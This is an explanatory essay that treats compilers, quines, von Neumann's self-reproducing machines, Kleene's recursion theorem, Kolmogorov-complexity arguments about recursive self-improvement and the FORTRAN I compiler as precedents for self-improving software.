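# Programs that write programs: compilers, metaprogramming and program synthesis as precedents for self-improving machines

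## What it means for a program to write a program

A program generator is a program whose output is another program. The most common kind is the compiler, which turns the text a programmer writes into instructions a processor can run, and programmers have relied on compilers since the 1950s. Other generators produce compilers, search for a program that meets a stated requirement, or, like the large language models of the 2020s, write code in response to a request in English. Nearly all software passes through at least one program generator before it runs. More speculatively, a machine that could write a better version of itself might do so repeatedly, and some people cite compilers that compile their own source code as an early and harmless case of this.

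### Some vocabulary

Source code is the text a programmer writes, such as `total = price * 3`. A processor runs only machine code, which is made of numbers that stand for very small operations. On Intel-type chips, for example, the three bytes 6B C0 03 multiply the contents of one storage slot by three. An interpreter is a program that carries out source code directly. Python's interpreter, given `print(2 * 3)`, prints 6 and leaves no translated program behind. A compiler instead translates source code into another program that behaves the same way. Given `total = price * 3;`, a C compiler produces machine code that can do the multiplication later without the compiler.

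A specification is a statement of what a program must do, for example "return the same numbers, smallest first". It may be a formula, a handful of examples, or an older program whose behaviour the new one must match. A verifier checks whether a finished program is acceptable, for example by running a test that feeds in 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3. A program can pass the verifier without meeting the specification. For example, a program that prints 1, 2, 3 whatever the input would pass that test without sorting anything. A second test with different numbers would expose it, but no finite number of tests can cover every possible list, so some programmers use a mathematical proof.

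### Turing's universal machine

The idea that one program can handle another is older than the electronic computer. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of logic are provable. To define "mechanical procedure" exactly, he described an imaginary machine with a finite list of internal states and a tape divided into squares. At each step the machine scans the symbol on one square. A table of rules then determines, from that symbol and the current state alone, what the machine prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

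A machine of this sort does one job. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately without end, and a different job needs a different table of rules. Turing then wrote the table itself as a string of symbols. In his code, the rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA followed by a semicolon. D followed by As stands for a state, D followed by Cs stands for a symbol (a bare D is a blank), and R means a move to the right. Replacing each character with a digit turns the rule into 3133253117. The example's four rules, joined together, make a 47-digit number. That number determines everything the machine will do, and it can be written on another machine's tape.

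De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, describes how the universal machine imitates another machine by working from a description of it. One stretch of tape holds the other machine's rules, and another holds a running record of its tape contents, its state, and the square it is scanning. The universal machine takes the latest entry in the record, finds the rule that matches its state and symbol, marks what that rule prescribes, copies out the resulting situation as a new entry, and repeats. Its own table never changes, but it does a different job when the tape holds a different description, because the rules on the tape can, in Turing's phrase, be "taken out and exchanged".

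Rules and record lie on the same tape in the same letters, and the same operations of finding, comparing, copying and erasing work on both. A program is therefore data, which another program can read, change and run. Modern computers put this to daily use by keeping instructions and data in one memory, and six lines of Python are enough to show it:

```python
n = 5
product = " * ".join(["x"] * n)
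source = "def power(x):\n    return " + product
print(source)
exec(source)
print(power(2))
```

The second line builds the text `x * x * x * x * x`, the third wraps it in a function definition, and the fourth displays the result. So far the function is only a string of characters. Real Python's *Python's exec()* explains that Python's `exec` command runs code that a program has generated as text. Here it turns the string into a working function, and the last line prints 32. If the 5 were 50, the program would write a longer function that nobody had typed. But it would not have invented anything, because whoever wrote the second line already knew that a fifth power is five copies of a number multiplied together.

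### What Turing-completeness settles

A language or machine is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Writing a universal Turing machine in a language is enough to prove that the language is Turing-complete, and all widely used general-purpose languages are. The definition relies on the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute everything a mechanical procedure can. De Mol reports that most computer scientists accept the thesis.

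A generator that writes in a Turing-complete language can express any program, including a generator better than itself. No law of computation prevents a short, simple program from printing the text of a long and sophisticated one. A future language could make some programs easier to write or quicker to run, but it would not make new things computable. The definition of Turing completeness assumes unlimited time and memory, however, and De Mol points out that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

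Expressing a program is a different task from finding it. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ different texts of just 100 characters in an alphabet of 50 symbols. A loop of a few lines could print them all, then all the texts of 101 characters, and so on. It would eventually print every program that anyone will ever write, mixed in with far more useless text. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a self-improving system that works in a similar way. It considers every possible piece of source code up to some size and picks one that it can prove to be an improvement. The search is sure to succeed if such code exists, but no real computer could finish it.

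According to *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), the best superoptimizer of the time (a tool that searches for the best instruction sequence equivalent to a given one) could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs. To discover an expert's version of MD5, a routine that condenses a file into a short fingerprint, it would have had to explore a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³. Human experts consider only a tiny fraction of that space, because their knowledge of the problem rules out almost all of it. The larger number is best read as the size of the search without that knowledge. Turing-completeness guarantees that the better program is somewhere in the space, but it doesn't help find it.

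It can be hard to tell whether a candidate program is any good. Turing proved that no general process can determine from a machine's number whether the machine will keep printing digits forever or get stuck. The better-known halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, has no general solution either, and in 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. No verifier can therefore check all programs against all specifications, and Gulwani and colleagues accordingly class the task of finding a program that meets a given specification, in its most general form, as undecidable. Programmers can still do many useful checks by proving particular programs correct, restricting a language so that every check is certain to finish, or running tests and accepting the risk of missed errors.

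### Open-ended self-improvement

The idea of a machine that designs machines better than itself goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the later term "recursive self-improvement" to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve rather than only raising its score on some task.

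Open-ended self-improvement is a process in which each generation is better at producing the next, with no ceiling set by the original design. A program that only adjusts ten of its own numerical settings has such a ceiling, because some combination of the ten is best and the program cannot improve after reaching it. Open-ended need not mean infinite, since other kinds of ceiling always remain. Yampolskiy lists the physical limits on computation, as well as problems such as checkers, which computers have solved completely, leaving nothing to improve.

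The "self" in "self-improving" is meant loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the loop to include a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, but requires that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

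Three weaker achievements are often mistaken for this one. The most common is producing software, which the six lines of Python above already do. An AI system might write a growing share of its developer's code without its successor being any better at the work, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that rising AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. The second is self-copying, which produces a program exactly as capable as its parent. The third is rewriting code without making it more capable, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Yampolskiy classifies this as only self-modification, because the code changes but the underlying algorithm does not.

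A generator that rewrites itself to run in half the time but otherwise behaves as before makes the same product sooner, which is easy to mistake for real self-improvement. Speed can improve the product when a generator works by search, because a faster search gets through more candidates, but the gain can be small. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, a machine fifty times faster can extend an exhaustive search by only one character. Yampolskiy's test is whether the system becomes better at improving itself. A system that buys more memory does not pass this test, while one that engineers a faster type of memory might.

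Writers on AI differ on what counts as self-improvement. Yampolskiy requires gains that grow with time instead of running into diminishing returns. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, bases its distinction on the evaluator, its term for anything that scores an output. It calls improvement against a fixed external evaluator "bounded self-refinement" and considers improvement open-ended when the system also alters the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company uses this definition and states that it has not reached that point.

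A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. If people and AI systems in a laboratory together built a successor each year, and each successor was more useful in building the next, the laboratory would have a recursive loop in the sense of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* but would not meet Anthropic's definition. A program that kept rewriting its own standard of success could appear open-ended by the criterion of Chen and colleagues while getting worse at everything its users care about. The simple test of whether each generation is better at producing the next avoids both problems, if someone specifies how to measure "better".

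### Four questions to put to any program generator

A person usually supplies the specification, and the work this takes is easy to underestimate. Gulwani and colleagues observe that a complete formal specification can be as complicated as the program itself. Examples are easier to write but much more ambiguous. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, infers a small program from a sample such as "John Smith" becoming "Smith, J.", but millions of programs may fit that one sample, and most of them do something the user never wanted. Users also often do not know everything they want until they have seen a first attempt, so the specification grows during the work.

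*Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) separates intention, telling the system the goal, from invention, discovering code that achieves it. With an ordinary compiler, people do both. The programmer works out the algorithm, and the compiler's developers fix the translation rules and the order in which they apply. A program synthesizer searches for code that meets the requirements, so the machine does part of the invention. Solar-Lezama concedes that the boundary between compilers and synthesizers is blurred, because some compilers also search. By 2026 the shift had gone further at Anthropic, which reported that its engineers supplied the goal and no longer needed to supply the method, although Claude remained well behind people in the judgement needed to choose goals.

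The output program may be better because it runs faster, needs less memory, makes fewer errors, or does something no earlier program did. These gains are easy to measure in a program with a single task. Yampolskiy notes that general-purpose software is harder to judge, since a gain in one area can bring a loss in another, leaving it unclear whether the new version is an improvement. Chen and colleagues define a better version as one that some evaluator rates as better, so a claim of improvement has to name both the gain and the evaluator.

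Most software is no better at writing programs than the program that produced it, because it doesn't write programs at all. A compiler may produce an excellent payroll system, for example, but that system only prints payslips. When the output is itself a generator, a fair comparison gives the old and new generators the same specifications and computing time, and checks which returns the better programs. If the new generator wins, that establishes only one step of improvement. For the process to be open-ended, each new generator must produce a successor that wins the same comparison against it.

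## Self-reproducing programs, and whether a machine can make something more complex than itself

A chain of ever better generators could not start if machines could make only things simpler than themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann addressed this question in lectures in 1948 and 1949, which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and published posthumously in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). Von Neumann described two opposite conclusions that both seem obvious. The first is that complexity should fall at every step, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently needs a complete plan of it, plus the equipment to carry out the plan. The second is that complexity need not fall, because living things copy themselves, and simple organisms have evolved into far more complex ones. Von Neumann thought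 that biologists understood too little about organisms to settle the matter, so he turned to imaginary machines that he could specify completely.

### Von Neumann's design

He pictured a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts of about a dozen kinds, including girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut, and switches that pass signals. The machine catches parts as they drift by and joins them.

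The most direct design, which stores a full plan of the machine inside the machine, fails because the plan would be part of the machine and so would have to include a plan of itself, and so on forever. In a later version, set on a grid of square cells, von Neumann showed that a machine filling a rectangle of N cells needs a description at least 2N + 12 cells long, which can't fit inside the rectangle.

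His solution was to attach the description to the machine from outside and to use it twice. The constructor, A, takes the description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X from it, using up the description on the way. The copier, B, turns one description into two without acting on what it describes. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off. Suppose that A, B and C together carry the description φ(A + B + C). C first runs B, which leaves two copies of the description. C then runs A, which consumes one copy and builds a new A + B + C. Finally, C ties the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts both loose:

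(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The parent survives but no longer has a description. Burks points out that if B makes three copies instead of two, the parent can keep one and reproduce again.

The description φ(A + B + C) covers the three machines but not itself, so there is no infinite regress. The offspring gets its description from the copier, and a copier of fixed size can copy a description of any length. Von Neumann considered this the decisive step. He also answered the charge of circularity by pointing out that he had defined A, B and C to work for any X, and only afterwards chose A + B + C as the X. Copying the machine directly would have been harder because a working machine, unlike a description, reacts to probing and may change during the inspection. Living cells also use DNA in two ways, copying it when they divide and reading it to make proteins.

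The same scheme allows offspring that do more than their parent. A parent that consists only of A, B and C can carry the description φ(A + B + C + D), where D is any other machine, such as a calculator. The parent builds A + B + C + D and attaches the description to it, so the offspring and all its descendants have a calculator that the parent lacked. If a random change alters the part of the description that covers D, later generations inherit a different machine, D′. Changes to the part that covers A, B or C usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

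This is a real step upward, but somebody had to design D, and the parent carried the description of D from the start. Von Neumann considered a description as complex as the thing it describes. Mutation can produce a D′ that nobody designed, but nothing in the scheme makes D′ better than D.

### What von Neumann proved

He claimed, based on the design, that machines below some critical size can only make simpler machines, but that above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also conceded that the claim would stay vague until someone defined "complication", by which he meant what an object can do, not how intricate it looks.

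The manuscript von Neumann wrote in 1952 and 1953 is more careful. It lists five questions, and Turing had already answered the one about machines that can perform any logical operation. Von Neumann set out to prove that one machine can build another, that a single machine can build any machine of its type, and that a machine can build a copy of itself. He used the grid for these proofs, giving each cell 29 possible states and having it change according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He left the design incomplete, and Burks finished it.

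Von Neumann made only a few remarks on the last question, whether machines that build machines can progress from simple, inefficient types to complicated, efficient ones. He suggested that a machine could alter its own description in response to outside stimuli, and that machines competing for space might undergo something like natural selection, but he thought both ideas needed much more analysis. He had a design for machines that reproduce themselves and build whatever else their description specifies into their offspring, but no proof that complexity would grow explosively over generations.

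Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits the computer scientist Christopher Langton with later showing that a pattern can reproduce itself without being able to build anything else. Self-copying alone is therefore weak evidence for von Neumann's explosion, which depends on machines that can build something new.

### A program that prints itself

In software, the counterpart of von Neumann's machine is a quine, a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. The obvious attempt fails for the reason he identified. The program `print('hello')` prints only the word hello. To print that whole line, a programmer needs `print("print('hello')")`, which is longer than the line it prints, and wrapping it once more only repeats the problem. Two lines of Python avoid it:

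```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the entire program under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks the gap where the template itself should go, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign.

The second line fills the gap and prints the result. In `s % s`, the `s` on the left is the template, and the `s` on the right is the text that goes into the gap. The `r` in `%r` makes Python insert that text with its quotation marks and with the line break still written as `\n`. The output begins with `s = `, continues with the quoted template, and ends with `print(s % s)` on a new line, so it matches the program character for character. The program is therefore a fixed point, meaning that running it gives back the same program.

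The text in `s` does the work of von Neumann's description. Python follows it once as instructions for laying out the program and copies it once as plain data. Adding a machine D takes one more line in the template:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)\nprint(2 + 2)'
print(s % s)
```

This two-line program prints a three-line program. The offspring prints its own three lines and then the number 4, which its parent never prints. But a person had already typed `print(2 + 2)` into the parent's template.

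### Kleene's recursion theorem

Quines are a special case of a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. In plain words, a programmer may write any program as if it already had a copy of its own source code, and some real program will behave in exactly that way. To state this exactly, write run(p, y) for the result of running program p on input y. Let Q(x, y) be any computation that takes the text of a program, x, and an ordinary input, y. Then there is a program p such that, for every y,

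run(p, y) = Q(p, y)

If one side never finishes, neither does the other. The proof has three steps.

1. For any two-input program x, let s(x) be the text of the program "given y, run x on the inputs x and y". Producing s(x) takes only cutting and pasting, and by construction run(s(x), y) = run(x, x, y).
2. Let n be a two-input program that computes Q(s(x), y) from x and y.
3. Let p = s(n). Then run(p, y) = run(n, n, y) = Q(s(n), y) = Q(p, y).

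In the last step, n appears twice, once as the program that runs and once as the data it receives, just as the quine uses its template twice. If Q simply returns x, then p is a quine. If Q counts the characters in x, then p prints its own length. Q could also search for a better version of x. The Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, relies on access to its own code. The theorem guarantees that a program can have this access, but not that its search will find a better version.

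The theorem also implies that a tool that rewrites programs must leave the behavior of at least one program unchanged, though it might still make many programs faster. Suppose a tool f turns every program into some program. Applying the theorem to Q(x, y) = run(f(x), y) gives a program p for which run(p, y) = run(f(p), y), so p behaves the same before and after the rewrite.

### The complexity objection

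Von Neumann left "complication" undefined. Kolmogorov complexity, a later idea, gives it one precise definition and appears to revive the old worry. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million repetitions of "01" has very low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. Such strings are rare, and fewer than one in a thousand strings can be printed by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

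Suppose a program P₀ prints a program P₁, which prints P₂, and so on, with no outside input and no random choices. Anyone who wants to reproduce Pₙ needs only three things: the shortest description of P₀, the number n, and a fixed loop that runs a program, takes its output as the next program and repeats this n times. Together they form a program that prints Pₙ, so the shortest such program cannot be longer:

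K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + K(n) + c ≤ K(P₀) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c′

Here c and c′ are constants that do not depend on P₀ or n. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, and the double logarithm accounts for the extra bits that mark where the number ends. After a billion generations, n adds about 40 bits, or five characters of ordinary text, so in this sense a sealed chain of programs gains almost nothing, however long it runs.

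Mahoney (2008), in a mailing-list message titled *Is there a model for RSI?*, used the idea to argue against recursive self-improvement (RSI). He wrote that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (another name for Kolmogorov complexity). This is slightly too strong, since the derivation allows a small increase. He added that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

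Yampolskiy discusses both arguments in his survey of the limits on self-improving software. He reports a later proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the nth version is at most on the order of log n, and infers that such systems could gain very little knowledge in practice. But this bound leaves out a constant, the complexity of the starting program, which could be billions of bits for a large system. Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. He argues that the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem all along.

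He presents these as reasons for doubt and does not claim to have settled the question. He considers it the field's fundamental open problem whether a system can intentionally invent a more capable one. He also thinks present systems are probably so far below any ultimate limit that a system approaching that limit would still look superintelligent to people.

Yampolskiy also suggests that a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving no room for the result and leading to an endless series of self-models. Von Neumann's design avoided this problem. The objection is fair for a program that tries to predict its own next move by simulating itself in full, but it does not apply to one that stores, inspects and edits its own source code. Kleene's theorem allows such a program, and this way of working is closer to what a programmer does when improving a program.

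### Why the bound does not cap ability

The derivation is sound, but Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure here because it ignores how long a program takes to run. For example, a short program can find the prime factors of a 600-digit number by trying every possible divisor, so the factors add almost nothing to the number's Kolmogorov complexity. If the factors are large, though, that program would run for far longer than the age of the universe, and anyone who had the factors today would know something valuable.

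Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction contains the same mistake. A program that would eventually build a solver can "solve" the problem if it has unlimited time, but its user may need the solver now. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because their source code differs only in the number of games to play, but a person who wants a strong Go opponent would choose the second.

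In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues against the assumption that greater ability requires greater complexity. Filling a program with random bits raises its Kolmogorov complexity without making it more capable. He also imagines a short program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner might be far more capable than anything at the start, yet its complexity could barely exceed that of the code for the tournament. The better of two programs may even be the simpler one. For example, a program could predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by storing a hundred measurements and drawing straight lines between them, but a program with the equation of a parabola would be shorter and more accurate.

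Kolmogorov complexity does limit some abilities. A program must be highly complex to predict every computable sequence up to a high level of complexity. A sealed program can also solve the halting problem only for programs up to about its own size, plus a constant. Yudkowsky accepts this limit but expects real programs to fall far short of it. He would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 states solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. A program far below the limit can improve a great deal before reaching it.

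The derivation also assumes that no information enters from outside, which is rarely true of useful systems. An AI system that reads a new book, runs an experiment or receives a bug report takes in information that was not in P₀. Mahoney noted that about 10⁷ bits of genetic information produce a human brain able to learn 10⁹ bits. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes in full a later message in which Mahoney explicitly restricted self-improvement to processes that use only information available at the start, and therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. A proof about self-improvement in this sense does not cover an AI laboratory, which constantly collects new data.

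Outside data matters because some facts cannot be worked out by reasoning alone. If somebody tosses a coin in another room, a program cannot learn the result by writing a more intelligent successor. But an existing AI system has many inferences it has not drawn and much recorded data it has not examined. A successor that works through them faster would be an improvement even if its Kolmogorov complexity were no higher.

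### Information for observers with limited computing power

If Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure because it ignores computing time, a better measure should take computing time into account. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure, starting from the same puzzle. AlphaZero's training produces a large network that plays a board game better than any person, yet by the classical measures the network has learned almost nothing, because the game's rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe.

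Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It is defined using the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among all models that run within a fixed time limit. This total is the length of the model plus the number of bits still needed to specify the data with the model's help. The model's length is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits are the "time-bounded entropy", the part that the observer cannot predict and must treat as random.

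A good pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output no feasible test can distinguish from random, produces plenty of time-bounded entropy but almost nothing to learn. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, gives an observer more to learn, because small groups of cells form objects that travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules, but one with limited power does better to learn the objects and their behaviour, and so may end up with a more elaborate model than the program that generated the data.

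Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create information for such an observer, even though a deterministic process cannot meaningfully raise Kolmogorov complexity. This helps explain how a model can learn from data that another program generated, or from games against itself. They estimate epiplexity from a neural network's training record, most simply by adding up how much the network's error at each stage exceeds its final error. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. A system could therefore learn a great deal from its own output without getting better at designing its successor.

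## The FORTRAN compiler and the first automatic programming

In the early 1950s, programmers who needed to compute a sine or a logarithm often copied a tested piece of code, called a subroutine, into their new program. Copying was tedious and caused errors because a subroutine's instructions refer to numbered places in memory, and many of those numbers have to change when the code moves. In 1951 and 1952, Grace Hopper, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, developed a program called A-0 that did this work on the company's UNIVAC computer.

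### Hopper's A-0

*The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952) explains the method with the formula y = e^(−x²) sin(cx). The mathematician first splits it into steps that the subroutine library covers: square x, raise e to minus the result, multiply x by c, take the sine, and multiply the exponential by the sine. Each step becomes a line with a short code, such as "amc" for multiplication by a constant, and numbers identifying its inputs and outputs.

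For each line, the compiling program found the subroutine in the library, copied it into the new program and adjusted its memory addresses to match its new position. It also wrote the instructions to pass inputs to the subroutine and retrieve the results. Programmers could run the finished program repeatedly or add it to the library as a larger subroutine. "Compiling" here had its everyday sense of gathering existing material, and programmers today would call much of this job linking.

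Hopper wrote that "the compiling routine is the programmer", and expected a good library to cut programming from weeks to hours. She used "programmer" to mean the person who allotted memory, changed addresses and copied code. If the library lacked a subroutine, somebody still had to write it. She also described a routine that would take a formula, derive the formulas for its derivatives, and pass them on for compiling.

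People called such systems "automatic programming" because programming then included a great deal of clerical work. Bauer (1956), in *Use of Automatic Programming*, defined it roughly as devising programs that let the computer do clerical tasks the programmer would otherwise do by hand. Backus (1981) writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that to many programmers in 1954 the phrase meant only writing short names instead of numbers for operations and memory locations. Some promoters claimed that their systems had an almost human ability to understand what users needed, but according to Backus these systems often turned out to do clerical work inefficiently and to have many exceptions to their rules.

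### FORTRAN at IBM

John Backus, a programmer at IBM, proposed the FORTRAN project in late 1953. A computer centre's programmers cost at least as much as its computer, and finding errors took up between a quarter and half of the machine's time. Backus wanted scientists to write something close to ordinary algebra and have the computer turn it into machine code.

Most programmers did not believe that the compiler would produce good code. Earlier automatic systems had slowed their machines by a factor of five or ten, and programmers regarded efficient code as a creative achievement that no machine could match. The older computers also spent most of their time in slow subroutines for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part and a wide range of sizes), so a few inefficient instructions elsewhere hardly mattered. IBM's new 704 had floating-point arithmetic built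 in and did it about ten times faster, so any inefficiency would be obvious. Backus's team feared that customers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. They therefore treated the language as the easy part and put most of their effort into the compiler.

In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus's team told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and they kept giving that forecast until they delivered it in April 1957. The compiler contained about 25,000 instructions, and *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) reports that it took 18 person-years. In a 1978 talk (*Transcript of Presentation*), Backus recalled his annoyance at Alan Perlis, who used to ask why FORTRAN had needed 25 person-years when one of his own students had written a compiler in a summer. The student's compiler made no attempt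 to produce fast code.

Backus and colleagues describe an early job in which a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer guessed that writing the same program by hand might have taken three days. The team admitted that a single job of its own choosing was weak evidence, and this one was unusually favourable. Across their first programs, one statement replaced about 4 to 20 instructions, and Backus (1958) later gave an average of 7 in *Automatic Programming*.

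Better evidence came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records. Its average cost per working instruction with FORTRAN was about a quarter of that with hand coding, and the programs were about equally long. Customers adopted FORTRAN quickly. In April 1958, a year after its release, a survey of 26 sites with a 704 found that over half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. By that autumn, according to Backus, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for about 66 computers.

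### One loop through the compiler

Allen (1982), in *A technological review of the FORTRAN I compiler*, shows what the compiler did with a program that copies one table of numbers, ten rows by ten columns, into another. In FORTRAN the program takes five lines:

```
      DIMENSION A(10,10)
      DIMENSION B(10,10)
      DO 1 J = 1, 10
      DO 1 I = 1, 10
    1 A(I,J) = B(I,J)
```

The first two lines give the sizes of the tables. The DO lines repeat the last line for every column J and, within each column, for every row I. The last line copies one number from B to A.

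The compiler first reads and classifies each statement. If the statement contains a formula, the compiler must also parse it to work out what to calculate first. The copying line needs no calculation, but in P + Q * R the multiplication has to come before the addition. *The Fortran I Compiler* (Padua, 2000) gives a simplified version of the team's method. The compiler replaces each + with `))+((` and each * with `)*(`, then adds `((` at the front and `))` at the end. The formula becomes `((P))+((Q)*(R))`, where Q and R share a pair of brackets. The compiler sets up a temporary result for every left bracket and then deletes the unnecessary results, leaving one multiplication and one addition.

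The compiler next deals with addresses. Memory is a single row of numbered cells, and FORTRAN stores a table column by column, so the number in row I and column J lies (I − 1) + 10 × (J − 1) places from the start. A simple compiler would produce a program that recalculates this position for both tables on each of the 100 passes, doing 200 multiplications. The FORTRAN compiler instead examines how the DO lines change I and J. Moving down a column adds one to the position, and so does moving from the bottom of the first column (position 9) to the top of the second (position 10). The program therefore visits the numbers in the order they are stored, so the compiler can replace the two loops with one that counts from 1 to 100.

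The count goes into an index register, a small store inside the processor. When an instruction refers to an index register, the 704 subtracts the register's contents from the instruction's memory address, so the same instruction can reach a different cell on each pass. FORTRAN stored tables backwards to suit this subtraction. The 704 had only three index registers. One is enough here, but longer programs could need many more, and the developers found it too hard to plan the addresses and assign the registers at the same time. Backus suggested planning the addresses as if there were unlimited registers, then having later stages fit the program to the three available.

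To assign registers, the compiler divides the program into basic blocks, stretches of code with one way in and one way out. It then simulates the program many times to estimate how often it will pass from each block to the next. At each branch, the simulation picks a direction at random, using odds that the programmer can supply in a FREQUENCY statement. The compiler assigns registers to the busiest paths first, so most of the extra loading and storing happens in parts of the program that seldom run.

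When all three registers are full and the program needs another value, the compiler replaces the value whose next use is furthest away. For example, if the program will next use the first register, then the third, then the second, the new value goes into the second. Sheldon Best, who designed this stage in 1955 and 1956, had no published proof that the rule was the best. In 1965 Laszlo Belady proved that it minimises the number of loads in code without branches.

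The last stage writes the machine code. Allen prints the output for the copying program in readable form, and it comes to five instructions:

```
      LXD ONE,1        put 1 in index register 1
LOOP  CLA B+1,1        fetch a number from B
      STO A+1,1        store it in A
      TXI *+1,1,1      add 1 to index register 1
      TXL LOOP,1,100   return to LOOP if the register holds 100 or less
```

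The last four run 100 times, without a single multiplication, and the one register both counts the passes and finds the numbers.

### Which decisions the machine made

The compiler set the addresses, the register, the number of loops and the instructions, but the programmer still decided what to copy and in what order. If the two DO lines were swapped, the program would visit the numbers row by row, which is not their order in memory, and the compiler's shortcut would no longer apply. The programmer also remained responsible for mistakes. The first run of the 47-statement job gave wrong answers because one statement was wrong, and the compiler had translated it like any other.

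The output often astonished the compiler's own developers. Backus recalls that it made programs faster through changes they "would not have thought to make as programmers". The people who had written each stage could still explain what it had done. The rules they wrote also limited the compiler. It looked for regular changes in I and J only where a DO statement controlled them, so a programmer who built the same loop from simpler commands got slower code. It allowed tables of at most three dimensions, because the number of cases to analyse grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

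In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas remarked that "automatic programming" had always meant programming in a higher-level language than the programmer then had. He was arguing that automatic programming would not solve the software problems of a planned American missile defence. The early history mostly supports him. Hopper's codes were a higher-level notation than machine instructions, and so was FORTRAN, which IBM sold as an "automatic coding system". Programmers still had to state the procedure step by step in both.

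But the remark describes what changed for the programmer better than what changed for the machine. Slow systems with convenient notations existed before FORTRAN, and Backus thought designing the language was simple. The hard part was getting a machine to arrange loops and registers about as well as an expert, which many experts had considered impossible. This was more than the clerical work in Bauer's definition, but still far from deciding what a program should do.

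### How slowly compilers have improved

According to Scott's *On Proebsting's Law*, the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting observed in 1998 that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. If the capacity of computer chips doubles every 18 to 24 months, it would grow by a factor of 512 to 4,096 over the same period.

Proebsting's figure was a rough estimate. He supposed that 36 years of research on optimisation, the part of a compiler's work that makes the compiled program run faster, had sped up typical programs by a factor of about four. If the factor were eight, the doubling time would be 12 years, which is still very slow compared with hardware.

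Comparisons by people who knew the early compilers suggest that compilers did not improve steadily. Padua quotes a 1964 judgement that parts of the original register stage still helped produce better code, in many programs, than the new FORTRAN IV compiler could. Backus agreed that FORTRAN IV's first compiler produced worse code than its predecessor, and believed that no compiler matched the original treatment of loops until the middle or late 1960s. In 1982 Allen found that production compilers still rarely did as well on some of the same loop transformations. These are expert opinions, not benchmark results, and two of the three experts worked for IBM. Later compilers also had broader aims. For example, modern methods recognise regular changes in a variable whether or not a DO statement controls them.

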